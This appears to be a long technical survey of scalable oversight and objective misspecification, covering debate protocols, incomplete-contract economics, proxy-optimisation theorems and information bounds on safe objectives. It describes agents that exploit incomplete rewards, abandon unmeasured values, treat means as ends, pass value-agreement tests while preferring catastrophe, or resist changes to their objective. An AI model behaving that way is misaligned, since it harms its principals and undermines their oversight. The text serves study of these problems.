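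The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. If her conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, Bob can lower each probability slightly and make a true conclusion look doubtful. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion only needs a majority, ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

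If the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, telling the truth earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. Without stability, she loses this guarantee, but the protection against false claims remains, because for any strategy she adopts, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to little more than 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. An unstable argument can therefore lose even if it is true. This is a problem for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving those steps to proof-checking software.

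Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's only if each split is small, because its bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The definition of stability has changed since the first version of the paper in 2025. That version contained an error in the main theorem, which three researchers found and corrected before joining as co-authors.

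#### Objecting to a fragile argument

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her answers, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. A human judges the last subclaim.

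Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a method, and that a majority is enough to justify using it. If most of the papers actually oppose the method, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random will reveal a false report at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

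At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound is one in 1,024, and about 3,000 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking the whole tree of 99 papers per level would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does.

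Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment purely as a black box. To find a flaw reliably, Bob and the judge must together consult roughly ρ^d basic judgments. A much better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

### Learning to win, and doing without an opponent

A theorem may show that a winning strategy exists without showing that training will find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study debaters that must learn the judge's standards from one verdict at a time. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, while debaters that cooperate to learn the standards answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes. This weakens the case for making the agents rivals during training, although it does not show that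 such cases are common.

Debate also needs one of the two agents to argue for the truth. To remove this assumption, Chen and colleagues restrict the task to computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. A false result then requires many false answers, so a random sample of the answers will probably include a false one.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make this more efficient by using the fact that the prover is a program. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. If the prover has no storage outside the saved state, it cannot remember earlier questions and adapt its later answers to them.

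In tests on majority votes over as many as 67 million readings by an image classifier, the verifier looked up about 76 readings, whatever the size of the vote. About 31% of the readings would have had to change to reverse a typical result, so the chance of 76 random checks all missing a false result is less than one in a trillion. On the largest votes, the verifier took about an eighth of the time that direct counting took, but direct counting was faster for votes with fewer than about seven million readings.

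The prover took about 60 times as long as direct counting. The experiment used readings computed in advance, so this multiple would be smaller if each reading required running a model. On a separate task with no oracle, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the prover of a leading cryptographic proof system. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority vote, a verifier could sample about 76 readings itself, without the prover. They intend the method for computations that process the answers further, but have not yet tested it on them.

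### Where the specification sits

Each protocol checks an answer against something that the parties already share.

| Protocol | What the parties share | What the human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Classical interactive proof | an exact mathematical claim | nothing |
| Prime-counting debate | an exact claim and a way to split it | one number |
| Doubly-efficient debate | instructions for the task | one disputed step |
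| Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol | a rule for combining subclaims | the last subclaim |
| Rewinding | a computation with places for human answers | a random sample of those answers |

When a human is the oracle, the correct answer is by definition the one that the shared instructions or rule would give if the human answered every basic question. The specified objective is therefore the shared instructions or rule together with the human's answers.

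In the supplier example from the first section, the manufacturer would have had to search the register to check whether D was the cheapest supplier able to deliver within ten days. If a second agent, Bob, names a cheaper supplier that delivers in time or points out that D takes too long, the manufacturer only has to check one price or one date. It also decides for itself that "ten days" means calendar days, so the agent's interpretation no longer matters. A debate that works perfectly would return supplier B, worth 6 instead of 1, recovering the execution gap of 3 and the communication gap of 2. The specification gap of 4 would remain, because Bob gains nothing by mentioning that B ships defective parts when the question was about price and delivery.

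#### When the basic judgments are wrong

If the judge consistently gets some kind of question wrong, the theorems guarantee an answer that agrees with the mistake. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to persuade the judge otherwise.

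Occasional errors do less harm, within limits. The computations that Chen, Kalai and Xi study by definition tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers. In a stable argument, errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level. If one basic judgment in a thousand is wrong and ρ is 4, the conclusion of a two-level argument is wrong at most 1.6% of the time, but after five levels the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The actual error rate could be far lower, since independent errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote.

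Wrong verdicts do more damage during training. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where labels give the learner the answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. The doubly-efficient and prover-estimator papers both leave systematic human error as an open problem.

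#### Debating the specification itself

The manufacturer could instead ask the debaters whether "lowest price within ten days" is a good criterion for buying this part. Bob can then win by pointing out that B's parts often fail, which the manufacturer can check against its returns. Irving and colleagues describe a similar debate about where to go on holiday. Bob proposes Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, a concern the traveller did not have to list as a criterion. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks.

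Doubly-efficient debate has a formal version in which the agent proposes its own plan with a step-by-step justification, and its opponent can attack any step of the justification or the way the agent carries out the plan. The shared instructions contain little more than "check that every step of the plan is clearly correct, and carry it out", so almost all the information about what the principal wants has to come from the judge's answers, which the theorem assumes are correct.

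When a debater raises a consideration, the judge must recognise that it is important, which is easier than thinking of every consideration in advance. A hired rater who has never dealt with a faulty part may still not manage it. The judge must also weigh considerations against each other. To prefer A to B, it has to know that fewer defects are worth A's higher price, a trade-off the written criterion left out.

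The debaters have to find the omission. A single important omission falsifies the claim that a criterion leaves out nothing important. If Bob knows of one, he can win in one move by naming it. If he only suspects one, he is in the same position as in the factoring example, and the protocols that penalise fragile arguments could reject Alice's claim even if it were true. She would do better to defend a less fragile claim, such as that most past purchases under this criterion turned out well. Bob could then pick a few purchases at random, and the judge would have to decide whether each one had given the manufacturer what it wanted.

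## Objectives that leave out something the principal values

In the supplier example, the manufacturer lost 4 of the 10 available because its criterion did not mention defects. Adding a line about defects would have fixed that. Economists who study contracts have found that many omissions are harder to avoid, and computer scientists have worked out how much harm an omission can do when a capable agent optimises the incomplete objective.

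### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would state what each side must do, and what it receives, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Though it looks complete, it omits exceptions the parties presumably want, such as when a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

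Sometimes the parties leave an event out of a contract because neither of them imagined it. In other cases they know about the gap but leave it because the event may be too rare to justify the effort of drafting a clause, or because they prefer to renegotiate once they know more or to let a court decide. One side may also keep quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal private information.

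Both parties to a contract can understand an event that they cannot fully describe. In 1994 the economists Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli modelled a contract as a set of written rules that a computer could follow. Some agreements cannot be written this way, but in their model the parties can usually write a contract that comes as close as they like to the ideal result. In 2006 Nabil Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli constructed events for which such approximation fails. Both parties know how likely the event is and what it would cost them, but every finite description omits features that significantly affect their expected gains. The construction needs probabilities that violate a standard axiom, so it is weak evidence about how often such events arise in ordinary contracts.

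A clause is also of little use if no court can verify whether its conditions hold. A manufacturer and its supplier may both know that the supplier's staff have become careless but be unable to prove it. They then rely on what they can measure, such as delivery dates.

### Paying for one task out of two

Measuring only part of a job can make it a mistake to reward even that part. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In a version with two tasks, the agent spends t₁ on a task that the principal can measure and t₂ on one that it cannot. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The combined gain to both sides is

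B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²,

where B is the benefit to the principal and C is the agent's cost of effort. The last term is the cost of making a cautious agent's income uncertain, which grows with the agent's aversion to risk, r, and the variance of the measurement error, σ². With only one task, the principal would raise α until the cost of the extra risk outweighed the value of the extra effort. With two, α also changes how the agent divides its effort.

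Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends 10 hours a week preparing lessons and does not mind how she divides them between test drills and creative thinking. The school values the product of the hours spent on each, so it asks for five hours of each and gets 5 × 5 = 25. It then adds a bonus for test scores. However small the bonus, she now earns more from drills than from creative thinking, so she spends all 10 hours on drills. A larger bonus might persuade her to work 14 hours, but the school would get 14 × 0 = 0. The school does best with a fixed salary, even though test scores measure drilling well and the teacher responds strongly to pay.

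This case is extreme because the school values the product of the hours. If it valued their sum, the bonus would raise the total from 10 to 14. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why so many employees earn fixed wages, and why a magazine may pay freelance writers by the word but give its staff reporters a salary. They also report that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

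The principal can also redesign the jobs. If one teacher handles drills and another handles creative thinking, the school can pay the first for results without drawing effort away from creative thinking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward speed but not consideration for other drivers, so they may get better driving overall by rewarding speed less than they could.

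### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A reward function tells an AI agent how much each outcome is worth, as a contract does for a human agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons:

| Contract | Reward function |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every event | The designer cannot think of every side effect |
| Drafting is costly | Engineering is costly |
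| A court cannot verify some outcomes | No known method can train the agent on some outcomes |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |

They conclude that designers should expect misspecification and plan for it, as economists do when they look for the best incomplete contract.

Law and custom add terms that a human worker's contract leaves out. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase is in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, walks around it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. If she and her employer disagree about an implied term, a court can settle the dispute.

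Both sides know this when they sign, so the employer does not have to list everything fragile, and the worker can trust that nobody will expect her to finish the job if the employer locks her out. Without this support, an incomplete contract would be much riskier for both.

A general rule such as "disturb nothing" is a poor substitute. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, and then nobody would mind if the vase broke, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building all such norms into an agent is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose building agents that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action, much as people do when they anticipate guilt.

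Convention determines whether these implied terms belong to the specified objective, just as it determines what "ten days" means in the supplier example. If they do, the robot has misread its instructions, and the loss of the vase is a communication gap. If they don't, the loss is a specification gap, which the human worker offsets with a negative communication gap. The robot in the example has no information except its reward. A language model trained on human writing has plenty of information about how people feel about broken vases, so the harder question is whether it acts on that information.

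### Optimising with an attribute missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent that has no such help. Their model has four parts:

- A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and each attribute has a lower bound.
- The principal's utility U rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible.
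- The agent receives a proxy that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. It changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it if there is no limit.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The theorem holds for any proxy of this kind and any optimisation method.

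Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows one path the agent could take.

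| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, and stopping halfway would give the best possible result. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls below where it started. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers true utility by almost 2.

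#### How bad it can get

The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or is worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any u, any proxy and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually drives true utility to u or below when that attribute can fall far enough.

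The condition holds, for example, when U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, an extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The agent then gives up more and more of what the principal values for ever smaller gains.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case with two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6. One row below uses Neth's lower bound of 0 for y, and the other two show what happens when y can fall further.

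| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

x cannot exceed 4.33 no matter how low y goes, but the agent will still give up eight units of y to gain 0.02 of x.

The condition fails if the trade is always worthwhile. In another of Neth's cases, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true utility by 1, so optimising the proxy also gives the principal the best result.

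Neth points out that the theorem does not imply that an omission will leave the principal worse off. If the first case starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a true utility of 4, and y cannot fall below 0, the agent raises it to 4.25. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is such a limit.

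Neth therefore suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. By the first theorem, optimisation then ends in a state worse than the starting one. Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness, because a principal only has to judge whether it prefers its current state to losing one of the omitted attributes completely. But like the original theorems, it covers only where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

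#### Remedies

One remedy is to stop the agent from changing the omitted attributes. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, if the proxy weighs its own attributes correctly. In Neth's first case, an agent that has to keep y at 3 raises x to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible total of 6.64. This remedy is difficult to apply because the agent has to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

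Designers can also keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in it also raise true utility. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), so at the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right proxy at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

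This works only if the agent never lowers an omitted attribute without using the resources this frees to raise a measured one. Otherwise, in the worst case, the principal can do no better than to switch the agent off immediately. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others fixed. If U is concave and C is convex, the process converges to the best feasible state.

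Neth objects that a principal that could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. A more modest approach is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and then try to build a better proxy. This only requires the principal to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult if the harm is delayed or something unrelated is also making things worse.

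*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests looking for omissions before deploying the agent. Developers would withhold some requirements during training and then test whether the agent meets them anyway. If it does, they have some reason to expect it to meet requirements they never wrote down. But they can only withhold requirements somebody has thought of, and those may be easier to infer than the ones everybody missed.

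### The right attributes with the wrong trade-off

Listing everything the principal values is still not enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that cares about every attribute humans care about but may weigh them differently. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and has accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can serve fewer meals with better ingredients or more meals with cheaper ones.

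Suppose the budget allows any combination of m hundred meals and a satisfaction score of q, as long as m + q is at most 10. The owner values √m + √q, so the best choice is 500 meals and a satisfaction score of 5, which is worth 4.47. The agent maximizes 1.1m + q instead. Giving up a point of satisfaction allows another hundred meals and raises this total by 0.1, so the agent serves 1,000 meals with a satisfaction score of zero. The owner gets 3.16, the lowest value of any combination with m + q = 10. The agent's objective included satisfaction, but it left out the owner's view that each extra unit of either attribute matters less than the one before.

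Cross and colleagues prove a general version for any bounded set of feasible states. It concerns the Pareto frontier, the states where raising one attribute requires lowering another. For any level η below the best possible value, some proxy with all the right attributes still drives human value to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less. Including every attribute therefore provides some protection, because the agent will at least end up on the frontier. The worst feasible state can be on the frontier only if the feasible set has an unusual shape.

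The manufacturer must therefore weight defects correctly as well as add them to the criterion. If it values each percentage point of defects at a penny when the true cost to the firm is a pound, the agent may still choose supplier B.

A small weighting error can also make an agent pursue a means instead of an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate goal to reach a valuable final goal. After reaching the final goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives the intermediate goal even a twentieth of the final goal's reward, the agent gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate goal forever.

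#### Passing a test of agreement

Cross and colleagues also ask whether developers could screen out dangerous agents by checking how often their values agree with human ones. Suppose an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Although the agent agrees with people on 75% of settings, it will set the switches so that the trains collide.

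If no state is perfect by human values, a test that tolerates disagreement about even one state will pass some agent that would bring about the worst state. A world of 20 on/off switches has about a million states, so the test would have to require 99.9999% agreement just to limit the disagreements to one. In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough, because an agent's values can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst point.

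These theorems prove that some bad proxies would pass the test, but they do not show how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the function with the spike unnatural. They still recommend limiting how hard an agent optimises instead of relying only on tests before deployment. One way to do this is to use a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of actions. It gives up some performance but is less likely to choose the one action that scores highest because of an error in the objective.

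### Does economics show that the losses are modest?

These models suggest that a more capable agent can leave its principal worse off. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that machine learning would increasingly steer society towards goals that are easy to measure.

Hanson distinguishes agency rents, what agents earn beyond the pay they need, from agency failure, what the principal loses because the relationship is imperfect. He expects both to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity, so a principal whose agents do twice as much would lose about twice as much but still gain overall. He points out that economists' models usually assume agents who reason perfectly and typically find only modest rents and failures. He doubts, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch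 would be worse off with cleverer advisers. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

Carlier and Davidson responded in 2020 with *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. They argue that most of these models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. This assumption excludes the accidents many AI researchers fear, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way nobody anticipated. They also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two.

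Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, gave the example of a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking that the only way to do this is to capture and store it. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so obvious.

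An agent can earn a modest rent while causing a disaster for the principal. Suppose storage costs the agent 5 and the reaction costs it 1. The principal knows only about storage and offers 5 for the reduction. The agent chooses the reaction and earns a rent of 4. If the reaction does 1,000 worth of damage, the principal loses 250 times as much as the agent gains. A principal that knew about the reaction would have prohibited it.

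In a comment on the article, Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He argued that if existing models missed a large share of real agency problems for this reason, economists would have had strong reason to write better ones. He added that simple models can be useful, as supply and demand shows, and that critics can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the unawareness in the AI scenario would be on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this counts against the scenario. But they thought such unawareness would follow naturally from a sudden, large gap in intelligence.

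Hanson's strongest evidence is that people often delegate without knowing everything their agents could do, usually without serious harm. But human agents generally have abilities close to their principals', and law and custom fill many of the gaps in their instructions. An AI agent that searches much more widely is more likely to find the chemical reaction, and it may not treat the harm as a reason to reject it. The models Hanson cites cannot predict how likely this is, because they assume the principal already knows about the reaction.

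The answer probably depends on how much freedom the agent has. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, 2026) finds that trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires almost perfect agreement on values. It also finds that delegating one particular kind can be worthwhile even when the agent's values are significantly wrong, because the agent may be more accurate or have better options than the principal. In Garrett's example, the principal could let the agent choose only among storage sites that engineers had already approved. The agent might still pick a poor site, but it could not set off the reaction.

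## How much information a safe objective must carry

If an incomplete objective does harm, the obvious remedy is to write a more complete one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information an objective must contain to be safe to give to an extremely capable agent. The bound can range from a few bits to more data than anyone could supply, depending on two quantities that are hard to estimate.

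### The model

A designer gives an agent an objective, the agent chooses a policy (a complete plan of action), and the environment turns the policy into an outcome. An outcome includes everything that follows. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the outcome is the full record of future requests, incoming data and logs. The true reward r* scores each outcome from −1 to 1 according to what the designer wants. The agent never sees r* and instead maximises a proxy reward, r̂.

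The agent knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. It makes no errors of interpretation or execution, so the whole loss is a specification gap. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

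Marklund and colleagues measure how much information a proxy carries about the true reward by their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If the agent builds the proxy from a message of k bits, the mutual information cannot exceed k. Twenty yes-or-no answers convey at most 20 bits, and fewer if the agent could have guessed some of them. A lower bound on mutual information is therefore a lower bound on the length of the message, whether the message consists of code, written principles or people's choices between pairs of outputs. Allowing the length to vary lowers the bound only slightly, from a minimum of 2,330 bits to an average of at least about 2,317.

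#### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the contemporary value, V₀, which is the best the designer can expect from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. For an energy company, V₀ is the value of having its staff run the grid as they do now while the agent does nothing.

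The primordial value is the best the designer can expect when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information. Suppose an untrained network scores a superintelligent robot's camera images more or less at random. The robot would rearrange the world to produce whichever images scored highest. Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be worth close to zero, far below V₀.

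The safety threshold, V†, lies between these baselines, and any expected value below it counts as catastrophic. This definition covers a wide range of outcomes. If V† equals V₀, even an agent that does slightly worse than doing nothing counts as a catastrophe.

### The bound

Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

mutual information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D measures how far the threshold is above a baseline B:

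D = V† log₂(V†/B) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − B)).

B is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that an agent with an uninformed objective gets. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.

Marklund and colleagues explain D with an example in which 8 of 1,024 outcomes are safe. Choosing at random from all the outcomes gives each a 1/1,024 chance, while choosing at random from only the safe ones gives each of those a 1/8 chance. The ratio is 128, or 2⁷, so it takes 7 bits to identify a safe outcome. When safe outcomes are rare, D is roughly V† times this number of bits.

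The designer has to identify more than one safe outcome, because any given one may be impossible to reach. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being reachable, the agent will go through about a thousand before it finds one that is.

The proof combines these two requirements. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Because no reward is negative, B can be the average, 0.01. Let the threshold be 0.5 and p be 1/1,000.

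1. The proxy ranks all the outcomes. Before anyone knows the environment, each outcome has at most a 1/1,000 chance of being the one that happens.
2. The probability is therefore spread over at least 1,000 outcomes. The best case for the designer is that it is spread evenly over the top 1,000 in the ranking.
3. For the expected reward to reach 0.5, half of those 1,000 must be good on average. An arbitrary list would contain only ten good ones.
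4. Raising one entry's chance of being good from 1% to 50% takes at least D = 2.33 bits. The rewards are independent, so information about one entry does not help with the next, and the whole list needs about 2,330 bits.

The table shows how the bound changes with B and p when the threshold stays at 0.5.

| Baseline B | p = 1 | p = 1/1,000 | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 2,330 bits | 2.33 billion bits |
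| one in a million | 8.97 bits | 8,970 bits | 8.97 billion bits |
| one in a trillion | 18.9 bits | 18,900 bits | 18.9 billion bits |

The bound depends far more on how hard outcomes are to attain than on how rare good outcomes are. Making outcomes a million times harder to attain multiplies the bound by a million, while making good outcomes ten billion times rarer multiplies it by about eight.

Whether these numbers are prohibitive depends on how the designer supplies the information. In ordinary text, 2,330 bits is about 290 characters, and 2.33 billion bits is about 290 megabytes. Language models train on far more text, some of which concerns what people want. But a comparison between two outcomes yields at most one bit. At ten seconds each, 2,330 comparisons would take less than a day, and 2.33 billion would take one person more than 3,000 working years. Some method could meet the bound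 unless safe outcomes are unimaginably rare, attainability is extremely low, or both.

### Reasons to expect a large number

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, for which they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

The estimate of terabytes is too high unless safe outcomes are almost unique. By the paper's own calculation, the designer needs only enough bits to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe that outcome in full. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if B is about one in 2^(16 trillion), as if only one of all possible two-terabyte records were safe.

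Safe records are rare in this sense because most long strings of bits are noise that no working power grid would produce. But the theorem assumes that the agent cannot apply one rule to many outcomes. If it could, a designer could exclude the noise with a short rule.

The argument about attainability is stronger. An exact record includes every request and all incoming data, so any particular record is very unlikely, whatever the agent does. But the bound depends on the most attainable outcome. If the agent could reliably delete itself at the start and leave an empty record, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to 2.33 bits. The designer might still need a great deal of information, because the empty record has only a 1% chance of being good, but the theorem would no longer prove this.

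### When outcomes resemble each other

Independence means that an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. This is false for most things people want. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give chess as a domain where the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. This short rule assigns a reward to every position, even though there are too many positions for anyone to list.

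Theorem 2 partly relaxes the assumption. It assumes that the outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and that rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. A group's attainability is the highest probability with which the agent can reach any of the outcomes in it.

Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1/1,000 chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable is then 63%, so the bound falls from 2,330 bits to 3.7 bits.

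Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help this much, because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome and the bound stays at 2,330 bits. This is plausible for two records that differ by one character, but much less so for all the records that a designer would value equally. Nobody could bring about one exact record of tomorrow's electricity use, but the grid will almost certainly produce one of the many possible records of a normal day.

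The theorem also assumes that what is attainable carries no information about what is good. A real agent could learn a lot about what is good from its surroundings. For example, engineers built the grid to keep the power on, and an agent that studied its controls could infer that purpose without being told.

#### Objectives that reward actions

Telling the agent to do nothing is safe, even though the instruction carries no information about the true reward. If doing nothing is the best uninformed policy, it achieves V₀, which is at or above the threshold. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the theorem covers only objectives that depend on outcomes, and this instruction concerns the agent's actions. Training an agent to imitate a human operator also falls outside the theorem.

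Such objectives require someone to know which actions are good. A designer who does not know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, but cannot write down the steps. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect people to use consequentialist objectives for the most ambitious tasks.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that nobody has to build AI systems with long-term consequentialist goals that remain safe under extreme optimisation, especially at the intermediate levels of capability that matter most for making later systems safe. The theorem's relevance to current AI systems is also uncertain, because many of them stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly maximise a reward afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems might still behave as if they were maximising one.

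### When limited capability helps

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that optimises less hard. It starts from a default, a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It then maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − divergence from the default.

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's default probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two policies have equal default probabilities and expected proxy rewards of 1 and 0, the agent picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 5.

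Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero let the agent do better than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise, where a small η means the proxy carries little information. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward at first rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the default policies.

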